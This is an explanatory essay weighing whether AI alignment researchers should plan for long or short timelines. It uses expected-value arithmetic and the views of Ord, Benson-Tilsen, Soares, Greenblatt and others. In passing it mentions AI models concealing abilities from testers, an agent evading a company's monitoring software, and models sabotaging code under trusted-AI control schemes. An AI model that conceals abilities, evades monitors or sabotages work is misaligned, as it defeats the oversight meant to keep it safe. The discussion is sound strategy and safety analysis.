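# Should alignment researchers plan for long AI timelines because their work has more leverage there?

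## What it means to plan for one timeline rather than another

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people have for them, and above all to keep very capable systems under human control. They do not know how long they have before AI becomes powerful enough to remake the world. One of them might have to choose between two projects. The first would take a year and produce a better test for deceptive behaviour in the models that companies run today. The second is a mathematical theory of what it means for a machine to have a goal, and it might be ten years before anybody could build on it. If AI that powerful arrives in 2028, the theory will come too late to help. If it arrives in 2045, the test will probably be out of date, along with the models it examined, but a finished theory could matter a great deal.

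So the value of each project depends on when AI arrives, which nobody knows. Some researchers think alignment work has more effect in futures where AI comes late, and that people should therefore give those futures more weight in their plans than their probability alone would justify. Others think the same about futures where AI comes early. Both groups use the same few terms and mostly the same arithmetic.

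### A slow project and a fast one

The theory in the example has real counterparts. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) asks colleagues to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough that someone could measure them in an AI system. Levine illustrates this with a delivery drone, which can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, and which still does harm with a friendly goal if its map marks a motorway as the customer's address. In Levine's account, engineers must define what they want before they can measure it, then train for it, test it and deploy the result.

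Such work tends to go slowly, partly because some steps can't start until others are finished, however many people join in. Levine presents a line of results about programs that read each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Mathematicians proved that two such programs can reliably cooperate. Their proof assumed that the programs could search through arguments of unlimited length, which no real computer can do, so Andrew Critch supplied a version with a limit. How large the limit must be is still an open problem.

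Researchers call this area agent foundations. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes the hope for a mathematical account of agents that would do for them what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies. The Moonshot Alignment Program's study guide, *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, aims for definitions of agency, preference and learning that still work for agents with limited computing power in an uncertain world. This work is a moonshot, a speculative programme with a small chance of a very large benefit and usually a long maturation time. Maturation time is the time from starting a programme to having results someone can use. The ten years in the example stand in for it, and nobody has measured the real figure.

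*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends testing current models, which is an example of work that can be done quickly. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows development down, and wants plans that produce results within six to twelve months. The paper ranks "embedded assessments" high among its technical recommendations. In these, outside testers get access to an AI company's systems and staff and investigate incidents, signs of misalignment and abilities that a model conceals. Such a study is useful as soon as it ends, because the company can fix what the testers found and people arguing for a pause can cite it.

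### Timelines and transformative AI

A timeline needs a defined endpoint, because AI has in some sense been arriving for years. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Ord gives three deliberately rough signs that AI has reached this point: it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Ord chooses this threshold because people mostly want their plans to produce results before it, and the upheaval would probably disrupt any plans that come to fruition afterwards.

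A timeline is how long it will be until then. People often give theirs as a single year, but a careful person spreads probability over many years. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Asking someone with a spread like that which timeline they "believe in" makes little sense.

The arithmetic is easier if the spread of possible timelines is divided into short-timeline worlds, where transformative AI comes within about three years, medium ones, where it takes three to ten, and long ones, where it takes more than ten. These cutoffs are arbitrary, and authors choose different ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across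 time* (2015) counted anything within two decades as "soon", which would include today's medium timelines.

### Probability times leverage

Leverage is the difference a given effort would make if a particular timeline turned out to be correct. Forethought separates it from how likely that timeline is. Leverage is also different from danger, because a world may be in terrible danger while nothing a researcher can do would change the outcome. It depends on the effort as well as the world, so a funder and a programmer can have quite different amounts of leverage in the same future.

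The rule for valuing a project is then to go through the possible timelines, multiply the probability of each by the project's leverage in it, and add up:

value of a project = P(short) × L(short) + P(medium) × L(medium) + P(long) × L(long)

Suppose our researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that transformative AI comes in three years and a 30% chance that it comes in fifteen. Let one unit of leverage be a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of AI takeover. These numbers are invented for illustration.

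| Project | Leverage if AI comes in 3 years (70%) | Leverage if AI comes in 15 years (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of current models | 2 | 1 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 |
| Theory of agency | 0 | 10 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |

This person thinks early AI is more than twice as likely as late AI and expects the theory to be of no use, but should work on it anyway. People who buy insurance reason the same way. With these leverages, the theory is the better choice until the chance of early AI passes about 82%.

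The result is fragile, though, because the 10 in the table is a guess about how much a theory that does not exist would help in a world nobody has seen. If the number were 4, the theory would be worth 1.2 and the test would be worth more. The break-even point is a little under 6, and a researcher might find it hard to say whether the true value is above or below that. Oscar Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that the other factor, which timelines are likelier, has had far more attention than where people can have more impact, although a decision needs both.

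Leverage depends partly on neglectedness, or how little other effort goes into a problem. Cotton-Barratt suggests that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, a reasonable guess is that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it. The effect of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to that total. If late AI leaves time for ten times as much safety work as early AI, an extra year of research does a tenth as much good if AI comes late, other things being equal.

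Cotton-Barratt put numbers on this with help from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI. But they thought people could aim work on the early case about 1.5 times as well, since it is easier to see what will be useful, and that the late case would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 by 10 gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late case, despite the early case being less likely.

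A second model assumed that work today attracts more work tomorrow, in proportion to what people have already done. The comparison then depends on past effort, and the late case had received about three times as much as the early case. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the late case about 1.5 times as valuable. These estimates were the guesses of five to eight people, whose figures for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. The estimates are very weak evidence about what to do now. The form of the calculation has lasted, as has its demonstration that a less likely world can deserve more of the work, whether that world is the early or the late case.

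### Believing a timeline and giving it weight

Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is a forecast that long timelines are likely. The second is a claim about leverage, that work matters more if timelines are long. The third is advice that researchers should act as if timelines are long, and it doesn't follow from either of the other two alone.

The researcher in the table denies the forecast and can still take the advice. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt took roughly the opposite position, granting that late AI was much likelier but tentatively suggesting more work on the early case. Someone can also think that work has more leverage in late worlds but still work on early ones, because the advantage is too small to make up for how unlikely late worlds are, as it was when the theory's leverage dropped from 10 to 4. An argument that AI will be slow therefore supports moonshots but isn't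 enough to justify them, just as a forecast of fast AI isn't enough to rule them out.

The phrase "act as if" causes most of the confusion, because it sounds like an instruction to believe something. It can properly mean only that a timeline should get more weight in a decision than its probability alone would give it. Delaney, for instance, suggests that people should perhaps focus on "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which they think there is only a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. People can follow this suggestion without expecting AI by that date, and Delaney adds that in theory one should weigh every timeline by its likelihood.

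Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, gives a numerical example of this reweighting. Levin starts from a rough estimate, endorsed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, of when the most important decisions about AI will fall: 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin then triples the weight of the period before 2029 and divides the weight of the period after 2036 by three, arguing that early on fewer people are helping and it is clearer whom to help. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights are about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Levin concedes that the multipliers may be quite wrong. If they are right, the weight of the period after 2036 falls from 40% to 13% without any change in the estimate of when the decisions will fall.

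Someone who forgot this and took the 13% for a forecast would apply the multipliers again at the next decision, counting leverage twice and shrinking the late period to about 2%. The same mistake can also happen in the other direction. If the theorist in the table came to believe that AI really was fifteen years off, helping a colleague for a week with an urgent safety test would seem worthless. But by the theorist's own odds, there is a 70% chance that AI will arrive early, which makes the test worth a week out of ten years.

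Ord makes a related complaint about policymakers, who hear that experts disagree and feel free to pick the timeline they like. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. People who are broadly uncertain have to take every credible date seriously, but they can still put most of their effort into one of them if that turns out to be best after weighing them all.

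### How the debate began

The ideas behind this debate predate it. In July 2014, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that specific research done long before a danger arrives is often misdirected, and that the early years were better spent building a movement and choosing its direction. Cotton-Barratt's report was partly a response to this, because the danger might come early, leaving no later time to do the research.

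Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) first asked the question in its present form in November 2020, in an online forum post titled *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* Kokotajlo's own timelines and those of colleagues had been getting shorter, and Kokotajlo wanted to know what, apart from the probabilities themselves, should tilt plans toward short or long timelines. The post offered one consideration, that safety work may be more neglected if AI comes soon, but Kokotajlo was very unsure how the considerations balanced. Over the following years, people answered mostly with lists of considerations for each side.

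The debate sharpened in 2026. In January Forethought's note disputed the common assumption that short timelines offer the most leverage. In March Ord argued that people working on the AI transition probably underrate projects that need five years or more. Delaney drew up a new list and came down slightly on the side of shorter timelines, and Levin's reweighting in June also favoured shorter timelines. In November the testing organisation METR reported on how far AI had automated research inside the AI company Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people then revised their forecasts. That same month, Jurkovic called for plans that produce results within a year and complained that most of the field's non-technical people were working on things that would take longer.

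## The case for working on long-timeline worlds

Three years before Jurkovic's complaint, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made the opposite one in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who expected AI to take decades, thought too few people were starting projects that would help only after twenty years or more.

The case for slow projects has four steps:

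1. Some of the research that people need in order to align very capable AI is slow, and extra staff or money can't speed it up much.
2. Slow research pays off only if AI arrives late enough for someone to finish it.
3. If AI arrives soon, the outcome will probably be disastrous whatever researchers do now.
4. Researchers should put their effort where it can change the outcome.

Anyone who accepts all four should favour working on long-timeline worlds, even if they think those worlds are unlikely. Benson-Tilsen comes closest to this position. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that alignment research is slow and doubts that anyone could finish it in five years. But he doesn't want everyone to move to slow work. MIRI as an organisation agrees that researchers will probably run out of time, and has concluded that somebody should get them more. Ord tentatively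 accepted in 2014 that some research needs an early start, but didn't suggest that the situation would be hopeless if AI arrived early.

### Benson-Tilsen's advice

Benson-Tilsen uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that changes the world the way humans have, by working out how things work and using that knowledge to build powerful things. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody has good reason to believe that any current idea would make such a system safe, and therefore concludes that "If AGI comes in five years, everyone dies." This is a claim about leverage, and Benson-Tilsen immediately adds that it doesn't make AGI in five years any less likely.

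Benson-Tilsen therefore advises most people working on alignment to be open to lines of thought that will probably help only in twenty years. Benson-Tilsen also argues that many people can't do anything useful if AGI comes in five years, so they should work on what would help in twenty or fifty years instead of fretting about it.

The advice to plan for long timelines is hard to fault for people who can't help soon. An example is a first-year doctoral student in mathematical logic who won't be ready for independent research until 2031. If none of the projects open to the student would help in worlds where AGI comes early, the best project is the one that does the most good in worlds where it comes late. This holds whether the chance of early AGI is 30% or 95%. The student needs to believe only that they can't help in the early worlds, not that those worlds are beyond saving. But fewer people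 may be in this position than think they are, since even this student could leave the doctorate and campaign for a pause.

For everyone else, the advice depends on extra effort making almost no difference in early worlds. Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within five years. A fast project then beats a slow one if it does more than a ninth as much good in the early world as the slow one does in the late world. So the advice can be wrong even if early worlds are in terrible trouble.

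Benson-Tilsen has much longer timelines, so the essay hardly needed to settle this. It gives a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years or so after that, with a median around 2075, and calls all these numbers very rough. With a 10% chance of early AGI, the odds reverse, and a fast project has to do more than nine times as much good in its world as a slow project does in its own to be the better choice. Someone with that forecast would favour slow projects on probability alone. People with short timelines need the claim that early AGI means certain failure to reach the same conclusion.

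Benson-Tilsen singles out slow projects outside mathematics. One is enhancing human intelligence. If alignment is too hard for people today but smarter people could solve it, getting those people a year sooner is worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year. Another is developing a kind of empathy deep enough to let someone tell AI developers, in a way they could take in, that their success would kill everyone. One reader of the essay objected that these projects would improve civilisation in general, and that presenting them as a strategy for alignment was confusing. That seems right, but they are good examples of work that nobody can rush. If enhancement starts with embryos, for instance, the children will still take the usual time to grow up.

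### Why some research can't be hurried

Ord called this property serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper until they have built the ninth, so they have to start early enough to build the storeys one at a time. Research may work the same way if each deep result builds on the one before. In that case, hiring more people later is a poor substitute for starting early, because each additional person working in parallel contributes less.

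Ord was less certain of this than of anything else in the paper. It was unclear how many years ahead such work had to begin, and the business examples Ord knew of spanned a couple of years at most. It was also unclear whether the benefit of starting early outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Nate Soares (2022) took a much firmer position in *a note about differential technological development*, answering researchers who justify making AI more capable on the grounds that their work helps alignment even more. Soares objects that alignment needs two kinds of labour and that these researchers are getting more of the wrong kind. Some labour is parallelisable, meaning that many people can do it at once. For example, if researchers had good tools for looking inside an artificial mind, many of them could study it together. Other labour is serial, above all the search for the right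 concepts for thinking about minds. Work close to the observed behaviour of current systems tends to be more parallelisable, and work that needs a theoretical framework more serial.

Soares doubts that physics would have got general relativity without someone who could "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years". Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation has to learn before it can replace them. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, Soares doesn't think it can do so in five years, however large the field becomes.

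A toy model in Soares's post puts numbers on this. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that researchers can work on at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if the researchers get all 900 parallelisable person-years in exchange.

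There is no evidence for the figure of 25 years, and Soares doesn't claim any. But anyone who accepts the model must also accept that early worlds are lost. If alignment requires every piece, and one piece takes 25 years, then no effort can save a world with less time than that. The model also limits the value of an early start in late worlds. Beginning the long pieces in 2026 instead of 2031 changes the outcome only if AGI arrives between 2051 and 2056. If it comes sooner, neither start leaves enough time, and if it comes later, both do. So Ord's question about how far ahead the work must start matters a great deal.

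Two readers of Soares's post raised good objections. The first found the model convincing only if success requires a complete theory, because rougher alignment methods might be enough for AI of about human ability, which could then help align its successors. The second pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up when more people join, as it does in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve.

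The history of science doesn't settle whether conceptual work has to be slow. A reader commenting on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* listed Newton, Einstein and Darwin as people whose great ideas arrived suddenly, and estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. Darwin is a poor example, because he worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it. But the same reader noted that physicists spent decades searching for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, when what they lacked was a better concept. If alignment is like that, theoretical work on it is more unpredictable than slow. It might take three years or forty, so it would have some value in medium-timeline worlds too.

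Soares calls serial labour the bottleneck and thinks agent foundations deserves far more effort, but doesn't tell everyone to work on agent foundations. Soares is too pessimistic about the area to want humanity to depend on it. If the long-term future goes well, Soares expects the main reason to be alignment progress over the coming "years and decades". Soares acknowledges in a note that decades would be longer than Soares's median timeline, but expects that if alignment succeeds, there will have been more time.

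This doesn't quite justify acting as if timelines are long. Most successes could happen in long-timeline worlds even if one more researcher would make little difference there, because some of those worlds might have gone well anyway.

### The cost of starting too early

Ord thought that serial depth often mattered less than the difficulty of seeing what would help against a danger, which grows the further off the danger is. He imagined a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It might turn out that a different risk was greater, that a different part of AI was the critical one, that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord found it quite plausible that, for these reasons, specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same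 research done later. He based this estimate on judgement rather than a calculation.

This discount matters only if somebody can do the work later. If a theory takes 25 years and AGI is 30 years off, a researcher who waits 15 years for a clearer view will not finish in time, so it is better to start now, even for a tenth of the value. If the theory takes three years, the researcher loses little by waiting. Serial depth and nearsightedness therefore conflict most in the projects this debate is about, which take many years and aim at a kind of AI that nobody has seen.

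Ord proposed spending the early years on work that would be useful whatever form the danger took. An hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Money, influence and skilled people can all move to a different problem once the danger is better understood, but a half-finished theory usually can't. Ord thought that using labour early for growth, or for finding a better direction, plausibly could produce ten times as much value. There seemed to be plenty of time for this, since a then-recent survey of 174 experts had given 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI.

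Ord did allow for some early technical research, but mainly for its indirect effects. It might show whether the risk was credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, or keep a young movement from becoming too abstract.

Ord's paper supports only part of the case. Ord agrees that people with decades ahead of them should do work that takes decades to produce results. But Ord thought the best such work was building a field, and anyone who takes nearsightedness seriously should be wary of ten-year technical programmes in particular.

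MIRI's record gives some support to Ord's caution. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy projects in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer push had "largely failed". Research fails for many reasons, and one organisation's history can't show whether field-building would have done better. In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, which had published the paper from the Global Priorities Project, shared it again and asked whether people should have spent the intervening years building up funding, power and general expertise. One reader thought that the movement had several times drained resources from the things that were making it grow.

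### The portfolio argument

Benson-Tilsen also argues for long-timeline work without assuming that timelines are probably long or that short-timeline worlds are hopeless. Suppose everyone correctly believes that AGI will probably come within ten years. Each funder ranks projects by that belief and pays for the top few. Projects that help within ten years fill the top of every list, so a project that would help in thirty years but not in ten gets no money, even though there is some chance that AGI will take thirty years.

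Each funder mistakenly looks at how good a project is and not at how much money similar projects already have. Suppose ten funders have a million dollars each. The first million spent on fast projects buys 10 units of value, the second buys 5, the third 3.3, and the nth 10/n. Slow projects follow the same pattern but start at 2. These values are made up and already include the probability of each timeline.

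| Millions on fast projects | Millions on slow projects | Value of fast projects | Value of slow projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 29.3 | 0 | 29.3 |
| 9 | 1 | 28.3 | 2.0 | 30.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 22.8 | 4.6 | 27.4 |

The first million spent on fast projects buys 10 units, while the first million spent on slow projects buys 2, so every funder who compares them picks fast projects. But the tenth million spent on fast projects buys only 1 unit, so one funder should switch to slow projects. If five switch, the result is worse than if none had.

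Benson-Tilsen is therefore right that a correct belief can produce a bad portfolio, but this argument applies only to the next few people or grants. It doesn't show that most researchers should move to slow work. If fast projects stayed valuable as funding grew, so that the tenth million still bought more than 2 units, there would be no gap to fill. Benson-Tilsen's request is modest enough to fit this narrower conclusion, since it is for work on AGI arriving in 20 or 50 years "in addition to" work on AGI arriving in the next ten.

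The argument also assumes that funders think alike and don't look at what the others are paying for. Funders who disagree about timelines would fill some of the gap without meaning to. But Benson-Tilsen describes how the gap could persist. Researchers don't propose slow projects because they expect no money for them, and funders see no good proposals and don't much mind. In comments under the essay, Benson-Tilsen calls investment in decades-long plans "mistakenly low" and reports that almost everyone who hears of such a plan dismisses it because they expect AGI within a decade. This is the impression of one person with plans to promote. Benson-Tilsen also concedes that many people who used to work on such plans have switched to plans of three to ten years, so the field's behaviour isn't obviously incoherent.

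### What researchers on slow agendas have done

MIRI's staff changed their priorities as their timelines shortened. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that they had become moderately more confident of AGI before 2035, and that this changed which research was likely to produce useful results in time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median timeline was nine years. Its 2024 strategy put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

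MIRI thus accepts that alignment research is slow and will very probably come too late, but it wants to turn short-timeline worlds into long ones rather than have people do the slow research anyway. That option is a problem for the four-step argument, because short-timeline worlds can still be saved if governments can be persuaded to halt AI development. A halt would also give people doing slow research the time they need.

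MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter that its agent foundations team had left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. In August one of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had no new funding. The portfolio argument would predict this, though a month isn't long to wait for a grant. By September 2026 Demski had joined a new team at an organisation called Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists five members, including Scott Garrabrant, also from the old MIRI team, and says that they will soon recruit more. The team is small, but somebody is backing slow work, so the gap isn't as complete as in Benson-Tilsen's example.

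Gillen justifies the team's work without appealing to long timelines, arguing that people must fundamentally change how they understand minds before they can build superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they haven't seen yet, and Gillen wants a theory that would let AI researchers do the same. If Gillen is right, the research is necessary whenever AI arrives, but that doesn't mean there is time to finish it.

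Demski has changed position on timelines while staying in the field. In a 2025 dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski described a median estimate for superintelligence that was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and only a few years away after talking to Kokotajlo. More recently Demski had leaned toward the short end, partly because of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Demski took this as a sign that AI companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped working. The forecast *AI 2027* also persuaded Demski that AI could lag behind in many abilities and still take off if it kept improving at the ones that speed up AI research. Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at about 50%.

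Benson-Tilsen has changed position much less, writing of the 2023 essay that "I still basically think all of this" and conceding only that AI might form some new concepts of its own. Demski came to expect AI within a few years but still joined a team doing slow research, which is more awkward for the argument from long timelines. One possible reason for such a choice, given in Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), is that AI systems could finish what human researchers have only begun.

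## The case for working on short-timeline worlds

Ryan Greenblatt accepts Ord's advice to plan for a wide range of dates, but thinks most of the field's labour, counting better researchers for more, should still focus on the early ones. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety and security organisation Redwood Research, made this case in a 2026 comment on *Broad Timelines*.

Part of Greenblatt's comment is a forecast that AI has an even chance of fully automating its own research and development within five years. The rest is about leverage, and someone with longer timelines could accept it. Greenblatt argues that worlds where AI comes early receive less work, are easier to prepare for, are more dangerous and are easier to think about concretely. He also expects work aimed at early AI to keep more of its value if AI comes late than work aimed at late AI would keep if AI comes early.

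### Fewer people to do the work

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who will ever work on alignment are already doing so. Today's researchers will be a small minority if it arrives in 2046, because many others will have joined them by then, including some who are still at school. Cotton-Barratt made the same point in 2015.

Suppose a researcher discovers a way for an AI agent to evade a company's monitoring software. If advanced AI comes in 2028, perhaps nobody else would have found it in time. If it comes in 2046, other people have eighteen more years to find it, so the researcher's discovery makes less difference.

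The gap could be very large. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has close ties to AI safety, at 10–25% a year. If alignment research grew that fast, the field would do 17 to 90 times as much work over the next twenty years as over the next three. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, an extra year of work today would then do 17 to 90 times as much good if AI came in three years as if it came in twenty.

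The real advantage is probably smaller. In a 2014 paper, Ord expected a movement's growth to level off once it had reached the people easiest to interest. The logarithmic rule also fails if short-timeline worlds leave so little time that success is almost impossible, because added effort does little at the bottom of an S-curve.

Ord accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he thinks the people already working on the AI transition are hedging strongly against early AI, and may even be betting on it. For most research, this weakens Greenblatt's argument only a little, because many more years of work will still be done if AI arrives late. It weakens the argument much more for research that newcomers can't take over. Someone who joins the field in 2040 can help test AI agents, but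 will be too late to do the first decade of work on a theory that takes twenty years to develop. Only people who start soon can do that work, and Benson-Tilsen thinks hardly anyone is starting.

### A world more like today's

Short-timeline worlds are also easier to prepare for, because less will have changed. If AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects that one of today's leading American companies will have built it and that there will be no binding international agreements on transformative AI. If that happens in 2045 instead, Forethought thinks China and the US are about equally likely to be in the lead. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before *Broad Timelines*, and that by 2035 a burst bubble could have eliminated today's leading companies.

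This matters for research on using trusted, weaker AI systems to constrain stronger ones, which Forethought considers the basis of the most viable strategies for preventing a takeover. Someone preparing for 2028 can build such a system now, test whether one of this year's models catches another sabotaging code, and talk to the engineers who might use it. Someone preparing for 2045 doesn't know who those engineers will be or whether the AI will work similarly. Levin concludes that research aimed at long timelines is at a disadvantage both because other people will have time to work on the problem and because researchers have to guess what it will look like.

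Ord instead concludes from the same facts that people who take late AI seriously should be less keen on methods that suit only today's world. This is compatible with Greenblatt's advice, because methods that fit today's companies and models have an advantage in early worlds, and someone working on late worlds should choose something more general.

The advantage may be modest, though. Cotton-Barratt's figure of 1.5 for better aim is based on five answers, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.

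Greenblatt's point about concreteness is that people reason better in "near mode", the practical way they think about things close at hand. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he spends nearly half an hour on a concrete scenario of how AI could go wrong. A listener can challenge the scenario step by step, asking who was watching the system or why nobody switched it off, which is harder to do with a warning about unspecified AI in 2045.

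Near mode can improve plans for early worlds, though Greenblatt's comment gives no evidence that it does. It can also make those worlds feel more likely than they are. Cotton-Barratt suspected that a preference for the close and concrete might lead people to put too much effort into early AI, but in 2015 thought the fear of looking silly, which pushes the other way, was probably stronger. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will very likely seem to have wasted them. That fear must be weaker now that the heads of AI companies predict powerful AI within a few years, so the preference for concrete dangers may have become the bigger bias.

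### Where the danger is

Greenblatt thinks worlds where AI comes early are riskier. Forethought tentatively agrees, mainly because it expects a faster takeoff in those worlds, which would give people less time to react and make it harder for weaker AI systems to keep stronger ones in check. But it adds that early AI is especially likely to come from today's methods, which may be unusually safe because current models learn from human text and pick up a deep understanding of human values from it.

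If early AI is riskier, it may account for most of the total danger even if it is unlikely. Delaney calls this "firefighting". For someone who thinks the overall risk is low, the typical world that ends in disaster might be one where AI arrives at the 20th percentile of their timeline. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two people who both give early AI a 20% chance.

| | Risk of takeover if AI is early | Risk of takeover if AI is late | Overall risk | Share of the risk in early worlds |
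|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 2% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Pessimist | 95% | 80% | 83% | 23% |

The optimist thinks early AI is ten times as dangerous as late AI, so most of the danger is in early worlds. For the pessimist, who puts the risk from late AI at 80%, early AI can be at most 1.25 times as dangerous, because no risk is higher than 100%. Late worlds are more probable, so for the pessimist they contain most of the danger.

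Firefighting, however, applies to people who think late AI will probably go well and early AI might not. Low overall risk isn't enough. For someone who puts the risk at 5% whenever AI comes, only 20% of the total risk is in early worlds.

Even then, it shows only where the danger is, which is a separate question from where work has more leverage. A community organiser posting as kuhanj insists on this distinction in *Focusing your impact on short vs long TAI timelines* (2023).

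Greenblatt makes the more specific claim that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier worlds, though he says this depends on his views about the risk and about which work is best. One possible reason is that riskier worlds have more risk to remove. If better monitoring of AI agents would prevent one takeover in twenty, it would lower a 40% risk of takeover by 2 percentage points, but a 4% risk by only 0.2.

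But the same monitoring might not prevent one takeover in twenty in every world. If early AI is dangerous because companies are in a hurry and skip precautions they know about, a researcher who makes those precautions quick and easy to use could prevent many takeovers. If it is dangerous because nobody understands how to align such a system, as Benson-Tilsen believes, monitoring might prevent only one takeover in five hundred. It would then lower a 90% risk by 0.18 percentage points, slightly less than it lowers the risk in the world where that risk is 4%.

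The cause of the early risk matters more than its size. Greenblatt's argument is strongest if much of that risk comes from haste, because one more careful person can help reduce it.

### Five hundred researchers and two dates

There would be another reason to favour short-timeline worlds even if they were no more dangerous. Suppose, as kuhanj does, that it is 2023, only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. Their planner wants to give the two cases equal effort.

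Having 250 people prepare for each date gives the later date far more work in total. If AI doesn't arrive in 2033, nobody has reason to keep preparing for that date, so all 500 people spend the next decade on 2043. The 500 people provide 5,000 person-years of work each decade.

| Share of the first decade spent on 2033 | Total work on 2033, if AI comes then | Total work on 2043, if AI comes then |
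|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 75% | 3,750 | 6,250 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The totals are equal only if everyone spends the whole first decade preparing for the 2033 date. A planner who thinks both dates are equally likely should therefore act for those ten years as if the early date were certain.

It isn't obvious why anyone should want equal totals, but Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule supplies a reason. Let p be the probability of the early date and x the share of the first decade's work that goes to it. Measured in decades of the group's work, the early case gets x in total and the late case gets 2 − x. Under the rule, the value of a little more work on the early case is proportional to p/x, and on the late case to (1 − p)/(2 − x). The best plan makes these equal, which gives

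x = 2p

up to a maximum of 100%. So at even odds, the whole first decade should go to the early case. At a 30% chance of early AI, 60% of the first decade should.

kuhanj thinks the amount of work on AI safety will probably grow, which strengthens the result. If the field does three times as much work in the second decade as in the first, x becomes 4p, and a 25% chance of early AI is enough to claim the entire first decade. This is a strong argument, and it needs neither extra danger nor better aim. But it treats a year of work on the late case as equally useful whether someone does it in the 2020s or the 2030s.

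### What can wait

Much of the work aimed at long timelines can wait, because people will have time to do it if AI arrives late. If AI arrives early, nobody can go back and do the work that would have helped. kuhanj compares this to a student who is unsure when an essay is due and loses less by finishing too soon than by missing the deadline. Delaney adds that, as evidence comes in, switching from short-timeline to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse.

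The obvious reply is that work whose steps must be done in order won't fit into the time left after 2033. Suppose the 500 researchers want to develop a theory that takes fifteen years. If they all spend the years until 2033 preparing for AI to arrive then, and only afterward start on the theory, they will finish in 2048, five years after AI arrives in the late case. For the theory to be ready in time, somebody has to start by 2028.

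This reply applies only to some research. A programme that takes eight years can start in 2033 and still finish by 2043, while one that takes twenty-five years would have missed 2043 even if it had started in 2023. In this example, an early start helps only programmes that take between ten and twenty years. In Soares's model, too, an early start helps only within a limited window.

Some agent foundations research may qualify, as may enhancing human intelligence through embryos. Delaney makes an exception for community building, because people can't rush years of growth at the end. Forethought thinks a strong AI safety community in China would also take a long time to develop.

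Even a large project can wait if many people can share the work. A thousand tests for deceptive behaviour, for example, can wait until there are enough people to build them. Some slow projects can wait too. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, so an author who expects AI around 2045 could spend the next ten years on urgent work and still have time to write one.

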